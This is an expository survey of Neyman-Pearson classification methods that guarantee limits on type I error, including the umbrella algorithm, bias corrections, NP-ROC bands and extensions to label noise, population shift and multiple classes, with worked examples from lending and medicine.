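Many users would skip the slacks and margins and choose the linear rule that does best on the sample with the empirical type I error held at $\alpha$. Yijian Huang's *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* finds that this procedure's population type I error is above $\alpha$ on average, because of the over-optimism familiar from ordinary machine learning. If the feature weights were fixed, errors in the estimated threshold would roughly cancel on average. But the procedure also chooses the weights from the sample, and it favours weights under which the sampled members of class 0 happen to look easy to classify. The resulting bias is of order $n^{-2/3}$, which is smaller than the random error of order $n^{-1/2}$, but it always raises the type I error.

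Huang's correction estimates the bias by repeatedly splitting the sample at random into halves. For each split, it learns weights on one half and compares the threshold that half suggests with the threshold the other half requires for the same weights. The average difference over several splits (16 in the experiments) estimates the bias at half the sample size. Multiplying this average by $2^{-2/3}$, about 0.63, gives an estimate for the full sample size, and the user shifts the threshold by that amount.

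Huang tested this on simulated cancer screening with a 5% limit on missed cancers. Class 0 is the patients with cancer, so a type II error is a false alarm. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs for one of the four simulated settings, in which three biomarkers are informative and the oracle's type II error is 53.4%. In the rows with six biomarkers, the other three are pure noise.

| Patients per class | Biomarkers | Type I error, uncorrected | Type I error, corrected | Type II error, uncorrected | Type II error, corrected |
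|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 8.1% | 5.8% | 47.3% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 6 | 10.6% | 6.0% | 44.1% | 56.5% |
| 500 | 3 | 6.0% | 5.2% | 51.1% | 54.1% |
| 500 | 6 | 6.8% | 5.2% | 49.5% | 54.8% |

The uncorrected rule has fewer false alarms than the oracle only because it exceeds the limit on missed cancers. With 100 patients per class and three useless biomarkers, it misses twice as many cancers as the limit allows. The correction removes most but not all of the excess.

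To keep the limit with high probability, and not just on average, Huang first lowers the empirical limit by a margin taken from the binomial distribution and then applies the same correction. The goal in the simulations was to miss at most 10% of cancers in 90% of runs. With the margin alone, the share of runs that broke the limit was between 14% and 40%, depending on the setting and the sample size. With the correction as well, it was between 7.5% and 17%, against a target of 10%. Huang proves only that the probability of keeping the limit approaches its target as the sample grows. The bounds of Cannon and colleagues and of Scott and Nowak hold at any given sample size, but Huang considers them too conservative to be of much practical use.

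Considerable uncertainty remains on real data. Huang applied the method to 64 women with breast cancer and 52 healthy controls, with a 5% limit on missed cancers. The classifier used blood glucose, the hormone resistin, age and body mass index. The correction moved the threshold from 2.290 to 2.259. The test would flag an estimated 62.4% of healthy women (the type II error), and the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of missed cancers was 11.6%, more than twice the limit.

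## How can any scoring method be given a guaranteed error limit?

Most banks already have a model that scores applicants and would like to keep it. The methods described so far either need far more defaulters than a bank has on file or work only for particular kinds of rule. In *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics*, Tong, Feng and Li (2018) showed how to put a guaranteed limit on the type I error of any scoring model, using as few as 59 held-out defaulters. They call their approach an umbrella algorithm because it covers every method that produces a score, including logistic regression, neural networks and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees).

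### The algorithm

The bank first chooses the limit $\alpha$ and the tolerance $\delta$, the accepted probability that its classifier breaks the limit. It then takes five steps.

1. Split the past defaulters at random into two halves.
2. Train any scoring model $s$ on one half of the defaulters and all the good payers.
3. Score the other half, the $n$ held-out defaulters, and sort their scores as $T_{(1)} \le \dots \le T_{(n)}$.
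4. Find the smallest rank $k$ for which $v(k) \le \delta$, where
$$v(k) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-k} \binom{n}{i}\, \alpha^{i} (1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$
5. Approve an applicant if $s(x) > T_{(k)}$.

The sum $v(k)$ is the chance of at least $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $1-\alpha$. It falls as $k$ rises, so every rank above the chosen one would also meet the tolerance. The smallest rank that does gives the lowest threshold, so the bank refuses the fewest good payers. The rank depends only on $n$, $\alpha$ and $\delta$, so the bank can work it out before it sees any scores.

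Suppose a bank with 200 past defaulters and $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$ trains on 100 of them and holds out the other 100. Then $v(100)$ is 0.6%, $v(99)$ is 3.7% and $v(98)$ is 11.8%, so the threshold is the 99th-lowest held-out score. Only one held-out defaulter scores above it, even though five would be 5% of the held-out group.

### Why the bound holds

Let $F(t)$ be the share of all defaulters, not only those on file, whose score is at most $t$. The rule approves defaulters who score above the threshold $T_{(k)}$, so its type I error is $1 - F(T_{(k)})$. Let $q$ be the score at which $F$ first reaches $1-\alpha$. If the limit $\alpha$ is 5%, $q$ is the 95th percentile of defaulters' scores.

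The type I error exceeds $\alpha$ exactly when the threshold $T_{(k)}$ lies below $q$. Since $T_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest held-out score, this happens exactly when at least $k$ of the $n$ held-out scores lie below $q$. Each does so independently, with probability at most $1-\alpha$. Therefore

$$P\bigl(R_0(\hat\phi_k) > \alpha\bigr) = P(\text{at least } k \text{ of the } n \text{ scores lie below } q) \le v(k).$$

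If the scores vary continuously, each one lies below $q$ with probability exactly $1-\alpha$, so the bound is an equality. If many defaulters share the same score, the true probability can be lower than the bound.

The method does not require knowing $q$, and the proof does not depend on how the model works or how good it is. A model that scored applicants at random would also satisfy the limit, but it would refuse nearly everybody. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package for problems with several ordered classes, also relies on the score being allowed to take any form. Fan and colleagues start from this step too when they add equal opportunity for two groups.

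The proof requires that the held-out defaulters play no part in training. A model usually learns to give low scores to the defaulters it was trained on, so they would fall below $q$ more often than new defaulters do, and the threshold would be too low.

The umbrella algorithm needs so few cases because it calculates the exact probability of exceeding the error limit for a single rank, which the bank has fixed in advance. VC-type bounds require more cases because they have to hold for every rule in a set at once.

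### Why matching the sample error to the limit fails

Picking the lowest threshold at which the empirical type I error is no more than $\alpha$ does not reliably keep the population type I error below $\alpha$. Tong and colleagues tested this rule on the worked example from the first section, where the score follows $N(0,1)$ in class 0 and $N(2,1)$ in class 1. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, with half the cases from class 0 on average, and applied the rule to each data set with $\alpha = 5\%$. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a population type I error below 5%.

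The formula for $v(k)$ predicts this. With 500 class 0 cases, the method allows 25 of them above the threshold, so it sets the threshold at the 475th score, and $v(475)$ is about 55%.

Five-fold cross-validation, which splits the class 0 cases into five parts and averages the errors on the parts, did no better. The score here needs no training, so the average over five equal parts is the error on the whole sample. A separate test set helped somewhat. When Tong and colleagues chose among thresholds by their errors on 1,000 fresh cases, 30.8% of the classifiers still had a type I error above 5%, and 8.7% had one above 6%. With order-statistic thresholds, the figures were 3.1% and 0.3%.

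### How many cases the guarantee needs, and what it costs

The strictest available threshold is the highest held-out score, and its bound is $v(n) = (1-\alpha)^n$. If even this exceeds $\delta$, no rank will do. The held-out sample must therefore satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

The minimum number of held-out class 0 cases is 59 for $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, 45 for $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, and 29 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ (the paper swaps the last two figures). For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 299. Since the algorithm holds out half of class 0, the bank needs twice as many defaulters in total. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the guarantee sets no minimum for the number of training cases, which affects only the type II error.

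At the minimum sample size, the threshold is very strict. A new defaulter is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ gaps that the held-out scores create, and $n-k+1$ of these gaps lie above the threshold. The average type I error is therefore $(n-k+1)/(n+1)$. The table applies this formula to $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$. Its last column gives the type II error the worked example would have at that average type I error.

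| Held-out class 0 cases | Rank of the threshold | Cases above it | Chance of breaking the limit | Average type I error | Type II error in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 1.7% | 55% |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 52% |
| 250 | 244 | 6 | 3.1% | 2.8% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 962 | 38 | 4.3% | 3.9% | 41% |

The oracle classifier approves the full 5% of defaulters that the limit allows and refuses 36% of good payers. A bank with 59 held-out defaulters can get the guarantee, but it would refuse more than half of good payers.

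Experiments agree closely with these figures. Tong and colleagues ran six scoring methods on two kinds of simulated data with three features, 1,000 cases and about 250 held-out class 0 cases. The average type I error was between 2.78% and 2.82% in all twelve settings, and the violation rate was between 2.0% and 3.6%. The type II errors varied widely. On the data where both classes are normally distributed, they ranged from 19% for linear discriminant analysis, which is designed for such data, to 34% for support vector machines. The oracle's error would be about 12%. The limit holds for any score, but a poor score leads to more refusals.

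Li and colleagues repeated their test of cost-sensitive tuning using the umbrella algorithm, with both the limit and the tolerance set at 10%. In the twelve settings where tuning had exceeded the limit in up to 82.5% of runs, the umbrella algorithm exceeded it in at most 11%, which is within sampling noise of the 10% tolerance for 200 runs.

The limit also holds when the data are imbalanced. Feng and colleagues kept 300 training cases in class 0 and raised the number in class 1 from 300 to 38,400. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, the average type I error stayed below 5% for all four methods they tried. Randomly discarding class 1 cases until the two training classes were the same size often helped, and in one simulation it gave the lowest type II error at seven of the eight levels of imbalance. Users may resample the training data as they like, because the proof does not depend on how the score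 was produced, but they have to keep the held-out cases unchanged.

### Choosing the limit with NP-ROC bands

Some users have not chosen a type I error limit and want to see what type II error each limit would give. They usually use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots one minus the type II error against the type I error for every possible threshold. An ordinary ROC curve shows empirical errors, so a user who picks the point at 5% type I error runs into the problem just described.

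Tong and colleagues plot a guaranteed error limit on the horizontal axis. For each rank $k$, they invert the umbrella calculation to find the smallest $\alpha$ for which $v(k) \le \delta$. With 100 held-out defaulters and $\delta = 5\%$, a threshold with one defaulter above it has a guaranteed limit of 4.7%. A threshold with five defaulters above it has a limit of about 10%, although its empirical error is 5%.

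The vertical axis requires holding out half of class 1 as well. The threshold's position among the scores of these held-out points gives a lower and an upper bound on the type II error, by the same binomial reasoning. Each bound fails with probability at most $\delta$, so the type II error lies between them with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Plotting the bounds for every rank gives an NP-ROC band. If one method's band lies entirely above another's at some limit, the user has good reason to prefer that method there.

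In one simulation, Tong and colleagues compared two classifiers that each use a single feature. Based on the bands, one was better for type I error limits under 5%. With the other, a user who wanted a type II error of at most 50% would have to accept a limit above 20%. The population type I error at that point is only about 16%, but the limit is higher because the classifier is learned from a sample.

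The band holds for each error limit separately, not for all limits at once, so a user who picks an attractive limit after looking at the whole curve does not quite have the stated guarantee.

The Early Warning Project collects data on countries spanning more than 50 years to assess the risk of mass atrocities. Tong and colleagues used 32 variables, such as infant mortality, recent coup attempts and regime type, to predict whether a state-led mass killing would begin in the following year. Of 6,365 complete observations, 60 preceded a mass killing. These 60 form class 0, so a type I error is a missed mass killing.

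Random forests did best over a wide range of limits. The band suggests a limit of 21%, with a tolerance of 10%, to keep false alarms to at most 40% of the peaceful observations. The forecaster could then promise to miss at most about one mass killing in five, but might raise some 2,500 false alarms over the whole data set. Maximising the share of peaceful cases correctly cleared minus the limit gives a similar limit, 24.9%.

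Class 0 is rare, which restricts the error limit that can be guaranteed here by any method. Holding out half of the 60 cases leaves 30, and with a tolerance of 10%, the strictest limit that 30 cases can support is 7.4%. The proof also requires independent observations, but the same countries appear year after year. These limits are therefore better read as rough guides than as guarantees.

The neuroblastoma data set is larger than the one in the first section, with 43,827 gene expression measurements for each of 498 tumour samples. Class 0 is the 176 samples from high-risk patients. Tong and colleagues repeatedly trained on 374 samples and tested on the other 124, setting both the type I error limit and the tolerance to 10%. They compared the umbrella algorithm with each method's default threshold and with a "naive" threshold, which brings the type I error on the training data as close to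 10% as possible without exceeding it.

| Method | Threshold | Average type I error | Share of runs above 10% | Average type II error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression | default | 9.4% | 42% | 3.8% |
| | naive | 20.5% | 94% | 1.3% |
| | umbrella | 4.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| Random forest | default | 12.5% | 66% | 5.7% |
| | naive | 53.2% | 100% | 0.3% |
| | umbrella | 5.1% | 11% | 12.9% |
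| Naive Bayes | default | 10.6% | 54% | 14.4% |
| | naive | 10.9% | 57% | 18.3% |
| | umbrella | 1.9% | 4% | 76.3% |

The naive threshold does much worse here than in the one-feature simulation because it is set on the same cases used to train the model. A random forest classifies its training data almost perfectly, so even a very lenient threshold meets the error limit on those cases, but the forest then misses more than half of the new high-risk patients.

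With logistic regression, the umbrella algorithm misses half as many high-risk patients as the default and raises the type II error by less than three percentage points. The 11% error for random forests does not contradict the guarantee, because each test set had only about 44 high-risk patients, which makes the measured errors noisy.

Naive Bayes stays within the error limit but wrongly flags three quarters of the other patients as high-risk. This is probably because it multiplies evidence from thousands of genes as if the genes were independent, which pushes its scores to almost exactly 0 or 1. If enough held-out high-risk patients score 1, the threshold is 1, so no patient can score above it and every patient is flagged.

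Feng, Li and Tong (2020), in *nproc*, a free package for the statistical language R, provide both the algorithm and the bands.

### What the algorithm does not guarantee

The guarantee covers only the type I error. Tong and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that the type II error is close to the oracle's without assumptions about the distributions, and their algorithm makes none. The algorithm finds a good threshold for the score it receives but doesn't improve the score.

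*Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* observes that no learned classifier that converges to the oracle is certain to meet the error limit on a finite sample. A bank that runs the algorithm once cannot tell whether its sample is one that produced a classifier exceeding the limit.

The proof assumes that the held-out defaulters and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption can easily fail in lending, because the bank knows the outcome only for people it lent to, and a recession may produce defaulters quite unlike earlier ones.

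Because the data are split at random, the classifier depends partly on chance. Tong and colleagues suggest splitting several times, running the algorithm on each split and approving an applicant if at least half of the resulting classifiers do. In their simulations, using 15 splits instead of one cut the violation rate from 2.0–3.6% to 0.5% or less. The average type II error fell by at most 1.3 percentage points, but its spread across data sets shrank by 18–39%.

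Only experiments support the limit for this vote, but a weaker limit is easy to prove. Whenever the vote approves a defaulter, at least half of the classifiers have approved that person, so the vote's type I error is at most twice the classifiers' average. If each classifier has a type I error of 5%, the vote's could in principle reach 10%. A cautious user could run each of $M$ splits with a limit of $\alpha/2$ and a tolerance of $\delta/M$, which restores the guarantee but raises the type II error and requires many more held-out cases.

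### Adding a limit to cost-sensitive learning

The umbrella algorithm keeps half of the defaulters out of training, which makes the classifier worse when there are few of them. Cost-sensitive learning can train on all the data but doesn't guarantee a limit on the type I error. Li and colleagues tried to combine both advantages in a method called TUBE-CS. TUBE estimates an upper bound on the type I error of a cost-sensitive classifier. TUBE-CS computes this bound for a range of type I error costs and picks the smallest cost whose bound is at most $\alpha$.

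The core of the method assumes that $m$ held-out defaulters are available. Suppose the classifier approves a share $u$ of all defaulters. Li and colleagues replace its threshold by the highest held-out score that does not exceed it. This stand-in is at least as lenient, so a bound on its type I error also covers the original classifier. They show that the stand-in's error exceeds $\alpha$ with probability at most $(1-\alpha+u)^m - u^m$, provided $\alpha \ge u$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives

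$$\alpha = 1 + u - (\delta + u^m)^{1/m}.$$

For $u = 5\%$, $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 7.3%. Since $u$ is unknown, the method resamples the held-out scores many times with replacement, computes the bound for each sample, and takes the 90th percentile. In simulations with 50 to 200 held-out cases, the true error exceeded the resulting bound in 3% to 8% of runs, against a target of 10%. The true error exceeded the plain held-out error in about half of the runs.

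A simpler method would be enough for this task. For a fixed classifier, the number of held-out defaulters it approves follows a binomial distribution exactly, so the textbook confidence limit for a proportion would give a proven bound on the rate at which it approves defaulters.

The error of a classifier trained on all the data is harder to bound because no held-out defaulters remain. TUBE splits the data at random many times, trains on one part, and records how far the bound from the held-out part lies above the training error. It then adds the average gap to the training error of the classifier trained on all the data. Huang's correction for linear rules estimates over-optimism in much the same way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TUBE is not backed by a proof.

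They compared the methods on normally distributed data with 30 features and 1,000 training cases, with an error limit of 5% and a tolerance of 10%. The table gives the violation rates.

| Scoring method | Plain cost tuning | TUBE-CS | Umbrella algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 62.5% | 1% | 6% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.5% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 66.5% | 19.5% | 2% |
| Random forest | 30% | 3% | 5.5% |

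TUBE-CS generally had lower type II errors than the umbrella algorithm because it trained on more data. But with gradient boosting, it exceeded the type I error limit about twice as often as intended. Gradient boosting fits its training data closely, which makes the training error a poor starting point. On four public data sets, including diabetes diagnoses and bank marketing calls, TUBE-CS controlled the type I error clearly better than plain cost tuning. Li and colleagues used only logistic regression on those data sets and did not run the umbrella algorithm on them.

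They recommend the umbrella algorithm whenever the limit must hold strictly. They recommend TUBE-CS when the user can relax the limit a little and data are scarce, or when class 0 is too small for the umbrella algorithm to run. However, TUBE can also do worst when data are scarce. With 250 training cases and gradient boosting, the true error exceeded the TUBE bound in 28% to 54% of runs on one kind of simulated data, depending on the misclassification cost. With logistic regression, it exceeded the bound in at most 10% of runs at every sample size they tried.

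## What if examples are few, labels are wrong, populations shift or there are more than two classes?

The umbrella algorithm works with any score, but at the usual 5% levels it needs at least 59 held-out defaulters. It also assumes that the labels are correct, that future applicants resemble past ones and that there are only two classes. Real data often violate one of these conditions. Most fixes add an assumption or weaken the guarantee.

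### Few examples

One widely used lung cancer data set has 181 patients, 31 with mesothelioma and the rest with adenocarcinoma. A doctor who wants to limit missed mesotheliomas would need to hold out almost twice as many mesothelioma cases as the data set contains. *Neyman-Pearson classification* avoids this minimum sample size by assuming the linear discriminant analysis (LDA) model, in which the features are normally distributed in each class, with different means but the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

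Under this model the best score is a weighted sum of the features, $A^\top x$. Whatever the weights $A$, the scores of class 0 are normally distributed, so the threshold with a type I error of exactly $\alpha$ is

$$A^\top \mu_0 + z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{A^\top \Sigma A},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the mean of class 0 and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645 for a 5% limit. Nobody knows $\mu_0$ or $\Sigma$, and a threshold that simply plugs in estimates would often be too low. The method therefore replaces each term by an upper bound. For the mean score it uses the ordinary confidence limit based on the t-distribution, calculated from the held-out class 0 scores. For the variance it takes the largest variance that the features have in any direction, multiplies it by the squared length of $A$, and adds an allowance for estimation error. Both classes contribute to the estimate of $\Sigma$, so class 0 can be small if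 class 1 is large. The type I error then stays below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, less a term that vanishes as the training sample grows.

The variance bound is loose when many features are correlated, because the direction of largest variance may be nearly unrelated to the score. The table compares the two thresholds on the same sparse LDA score, at a tolerance of 10%.

| Data | Limit on type I error | Violation rate, umbrella | Violation rate, LDA threshold | Type II error, umbrella | Type II error, LDA threshold |
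|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 1,000 features, 3 relevant | 10% | 6.8% | 0.1% | 18.9% | 22.0% |
| Simulated, 2,000 correlated features, 5 relevant | 10% | 7.3% | 0% | 24.6% | 82.4% |
| Breast cancer, 22,215 gene measurements | 10% | 11.1% | 1.5% | 44.8% | 51.5% |
| Breast cancer | 8% | too few cases | 1.5% | too few cases | 56.5% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | too few cases | 2.1% | too few cases | 66.3% |

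The LDA threshold did better in small samples with three features. Otherwise, the umbrella algorithm usually did better once it had enough cases to run, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* recommends it whenever the score uses more than a few features.

Some of the loss looks avoidable. For normally distributed scores, statisticians have long had an exact threshold that needs no bound on $\Sigma$, called the one-sided tolerance limit. It is the mean of the held-out scores plus a tabulated multiple of their standard deviation. With 15 held-out cases and both levels at 5%, the multiple is 2.57. In the worked example from the first section, that threshold would refuse about 70% of good payers, against 36% for the oracle. With or without a bound on $\Sigma$, the guarantee depends on the scores being normal in the upper tail, and 15 cases are too few to check this, since on average fewer than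 one of them lies in the top 5%.

When class 0 is small, the split between training and held-out cases also matters. *Neyman-Pearson classification* proposes trying training shares from 10% to 90%, estimating the type II error of each by cross-validation on class 1, and keeping the share with the lowest estimate. In simulations with 100 class 0 cases, this lowered the type II error much more than adding a vote over several random splits did. Strictly speaking, it also voids the guarantee, because the split now depends on the sample. The paper's defence is that the user chooses the share once and then keeps it for all later samples. This preserves the guarantee for later samples but not for the one used to choose the share, which is usually the only sample a bank has.

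Another way to save data is to use known structure in the features. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* represents molecules that may be toxic or carcinogenic as multi-dimensional arrays of numbers that summarise their shape. For a 20 × 20 × 3 array, an unrestricted covariance matrix has about 720,000 distinct entries. The tensor model assumes a separate, smaller matrix for each dimension, with 426 distinct entries in total. It also assumes that the array of weights is low-rank. These assumptions improve the score when there are few molecules. The threshold still comes from the umbrella algorithm, so the minimum number of held-out cases stays the same. In the paper's repeated experiments, existing neural networks for such arrays exceeded the intended error limit 70–90% of the time when used without the umbrella algorithm.

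### Wrong labels

By one common estimate, about 5% of labels in real databases are wrong. *Asymmetric Error Control Under Imperfect Supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2022) studies how such errors affect the umbrella algorithm. Let $m_0$ be the share of true defaulters among people the bank recorded as defaulters, and $m_1$ the share of true defaulters among those it recorded as good payers. If the records are perfect, $m_0 = 1$ and $m_1 = 0$. The key assumption is that recording errors depend only on a person's true class, not on their features.

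The recorded defaulters are then a mixture of true defaulters and good payers. The type I error measured against the records is

$$\tilde R_0 = m_0 R_0 + (1-m_0)(1-R_1).$$

Any sensible rule approves good payers more often than defaulters, so the measured type I error $\tilde R_0$ is larger than the true type I error $R_0$. The umbrella algorithm limits $\tilde R_0$, so it also limits $R_0$, but far more strictly than the bank intended. In the worked example, with $m_0 = 0.85$ and $m_1 = 0.15$, a measured type I error of 5% requires a threshold of 2.52. At that threshold, the true type I error is only 0.6%, and the bank refuses 70% of its good payers.

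The correction estimates the gap between the measured and the true error. From the equation above, the gap is $(1-m_0)(1-R_1-R_0)$. The bank can't observe $R_0$ or $R_1$, but it can observe the approval rates $\tilde A_1$ among recorded good payers and $\tilde A_0$ among recorded defaulters. Their difference is $(m_0-m_1)(1-R_1-R_0)$, and therefore

$$\tilde R_0 - R_0 = \frac{1-m_0}{m_0-m_1}\,(\tilde A_1 - \tilde A_0).$$

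At the correct threshold of 1.645, the rule approves 55.1% of recorded good payers and 13.8% of recorded defaulters. The formula gives a gap of 8.8 percentage points between the recorded and true type I errors, so the bank can approve 13.8% of recorded defaulters and still have a true type I error of 5%.

To apply this to a sample, Yao and colleagues split the recorded defaulters into three parts, one for training, one for the candidate thresholds and one for estimating the gap. They subtract the estimated gap from the limit that the umbrella calculation guarantees at each rank, then choose the lowest rank at which the result is at most $\alpha$. The probability of exceeding the limit $\alpha$ is then at most $\delta$ plus terms that vanish as the samples grow. The proof includes a small extra margin, which they drop in practice because it made almost no difference. The minimum number of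 held-out cases does not change.

The bank seldom knows $m_0$ and $m_1$, so it has to guess them. The guesses must not overstate the noise, so the guess for $m_0$ should be no lower than the true value and the guess for $m_1$ no higher. In the simulation below, the true values were 0.95 and 0.05, and the limit and tolerance were both 10%.

| Assumed $m_0$ and $m_1$ | Violation rate, 200 cases per class | Violation rate, 2,000 cases per class | Type II error, 2,000 cases per class |
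|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (no noise) | 0.3% | 0% | 26.8% |
| 0.97 and 0.03 (too little noise) | 5.5% | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 (correct) | 7.8% | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| 0.93 and 0.07 (too much noise) | 13.6% | 46.2% | 17.4% |

Overstating the noise does more harm in larger samples, because the excess correction stays the same size while the safety margin that might have covered it shrinks. Yao and colleagues found that estimating the noise from the data breaks the guarantee even when the estimates are unbiased, presumably because such estimates are too high about half the time. They leave it to experts in the field to supply safe bounds. On a set of 4,601 emails with artificially flipped labels, correcting with the exact noise rates reduced a random forest's type II error from 15.2% to 12.0%. The violation rate was 8.0%, within the 10% tolerance.

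Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, estimate the noise from the data without expert bounds. Without further assumptions this is impossible. A sample can't distinguish, for instance, between good payers whose features are quite unlike those of defaulters, with many labels wrong, and good payers who resemble defaulters more, with somewhat different noise rates. The authors remove the ambiguity by assuming that the likelihood ratio has the form

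$$\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = \exp\bigl(\gamma + \beta^\top g(x)\bigr)$$

for some chosen function $g$ of the features, often just $g(x) = x$. This amounts to logistic regression on the true labels. The density $f_0$ itself can take any shape.

They fit the model by alternating two steps. First they use the current estimates to calculate the probability that each person is truly a defaulter. Then they refit the logistic regression with these probabilities as weights and update the noise rates and class shares. A round never lowers the likelihood, but the process may stop at a local maximum, so they advise trying several starting points. The bank then sets the cut-off at which the estimated true type I error equals $\alpha$.

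This gives much lower type II errors than the correction of Yao and colleagues, but it guarantees only that the type I error is at most $\alpha$ plus a random term of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The table uses $m_0 = 0.9$, $m_1 = 0.1$ and a limit of 5%, and shows averages over 500 runs with 1,000 or 5,000 cases per recorded class. The data are normally distributed except in the last row.

| Method | Type I error, 1,000 cases | Type II error, 1,000 cases | Type I error, 5,000 cases | Type II error, 5,000 cases |
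|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella algorithm, noise ignored | 0.4% | 68.9% | 0.6% | 62.2% |
| Correction of Yao and colleagues, exact noise rates | 2.4% | 42.7% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Empirical likelihood | 5.2% | 27.7% | 5.0% | 27.9% |
| Empirical likelihood, model wrong (t-distributed features) | 6.3% | 28.0% | 6.1% | 28.2% |

An average type I error of 5% suggests that about half of the training sets produced a classifier whose error exceeded the limit. In the last row, where the assumed form of the likelihood ratio is wrong, more data barely reduces the excess. The paper also tests the correction of Yao and colleagues with bounds in place of exact rates, but the stated bounds amount to assuming no noise, so that comparison is not very informative.

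Zhang and colleagues suggest combining their estimates with the umbrella algorithm to recover the stricter guarantee. This seems unlikely to work, given the failure of unbiased noise estimates just described. The error in the estimated noise rates shrinks about as fast as the umbrella algorithm's safety margin, so more data would not make the margin large enough to cover the error.

Both methods, and the finding that ignoring noise is safe, assume that mistakes in the records don't depend on the features. Suppose that, in the worked example, a bank refinances every defaulter with a score above 1 and records these people as good payers. The threshold that 5% of the recorded defaulters exceed is then about 0.84, but 20% of all true defaulters exceed it. The bank's true error rate is four times its limit, while the rate in its records is 5%.

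### Shifted populations

In the worked example, if a recession or a move into a new region raises defaulters' average score from 0 to 0.5, the old threshold of 1.645 lets through 12.6% of them instead of 5%. Labelled data are usually scarce for the new population (the target) but may be plentiful for the old one (the source).

Earlier methods for combining the two assumed that class 0 had the same distribution in both and that only class 1 had changed. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* allows both classes to change. The learner needs labelled samples of both classes from both populations but no information about how closely the populations are related. The procedure has three steps:

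1. On the target data alone, collect all the rules whose loss on class 0 is within the limit, plus a slack, and whose loss on class 1 is close to the best available.
2. Find the strictest limit, no lower than $\alpha$, that at least one of these rules meets on the source's class 0 data. Keep only the rules that meet it.
3. If some remaining rule is close to the best on class 1 in both populations, choose it. Otherwise choose the one that does best on the target's class 1.

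The second step uses the source to discard rules that met the limit on a small target sample by luck. It doesn't apply $\alpha$ itself to the source, because a rule that is good for the target may well have a higher type I error on the source. If the source is misleading, the target data still restrict the choice, so the error bounds are of the same order as without the source. If the source is informative, both bounds can improve.

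Like the method of Rigollet and Tong, the procedure controls a convex loss in place of the error count. It also allows some slack, bounding the type I loss by $\alpha + 2\varepsilon$ rather than $\alpha$, where $\varepsilon$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ class 0 cases from the target. The theorem requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most $7\alpha/16$. With its constants, a 10% limit and $\delta = 0.05$, meeting this condition takes more than 15,000 class 0 cases from the target, and with that many there is little need to borrow data.

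In the experiments, small neural networks learned to detect heavy rain at one location, the target, with the help of data from another, the source. They used far fewer examples, with 40 target cases per class and between 50 and 950 source cases per class. The limit on type I error was 10%. With an informative source, the procedure kept the type I error close to the limit, whereas training on the target alone exceeded it by more and had a worse type II error. With an uninformative source, the procedure did about as well as training on the target alone. Each setting had only ten runs, and the aim was to stay near the limit, not reliably below it.

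A simpler way for a bank to enforce a strict limit is to train on source data, however different, and save its target defaulters for setting the threshold. This works because the umbrella algorithm accepts any score. At a 10% limit and a 5% tolerance, the bank needs 29 held-out defaulters, fewer than the 40 cases in the rain experiments. Poor source data would raise the type II error, but the limit would still hold. Neither approach works without labelled defaulters from the target.

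### More than two classes

Many problems have several classes, and more than one of them may need protection. Let $R_k$ be the share of class $k$ that a classifier puts in any other class. The user chooses weights $\rho_k$ for the errors, a set $S$ of classes to protect and a limit $\alpha_k$ for each of them. The problem is then

$$\min_\phi \sum_k \rho_k R_k(\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_k(\phi) \le \alpha_k \ \text{ for every } k \in S.$$

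With a single error limit, a solution always exists, because the classifier can put everyone in the protected class. Several limits may conflict. In the worked example, the lowest type II error under a 10% limit on type I error is 23.6%, so no classifier can keep type I error below 10% and type II error below 20%.

Tian and Feng (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson multi-class classification via cost-sensitive learning*, solve the problem by attaching a price $\lambda_k \ge 0$ to each limit and charging the classifier for exceeding it:

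$$G(\lambda) = \min_\phi \Bigl\{ \sum_k \rho_k R_k(\phi) + \sum_{k \in S} \lambda_k \bigl(R_k(\phi) - \alpha_k\bigr) \Bigr\}.$$

For fixed prices this is ordinary cost-sensitive learning. The best classifier puts a case $x$ in the class with the largest value of

$$\frac{\rho_k + \lambda_k}{w_k}\,\pi_k(x),$$

where $w_k$ is the share of class $k$ in the population, $\pi_k(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to it, and $\lambda_k$ is zero for unprotected classes. What remains is to find the right prices. A classifier that meets every limit pays no penalty, so $G(\lambda)$ can't exceed the lowest weighted error achievable within the limits. The highest value of $G$ is therefore the best lower bound on that error. When the two are equal, a condition called strong duality, the prices at the maximum give the optimal classifier. Finding the maximum is fairly easy because $G$ is a minimum of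 linear functions of the prices and hence concave, with no false peaks.

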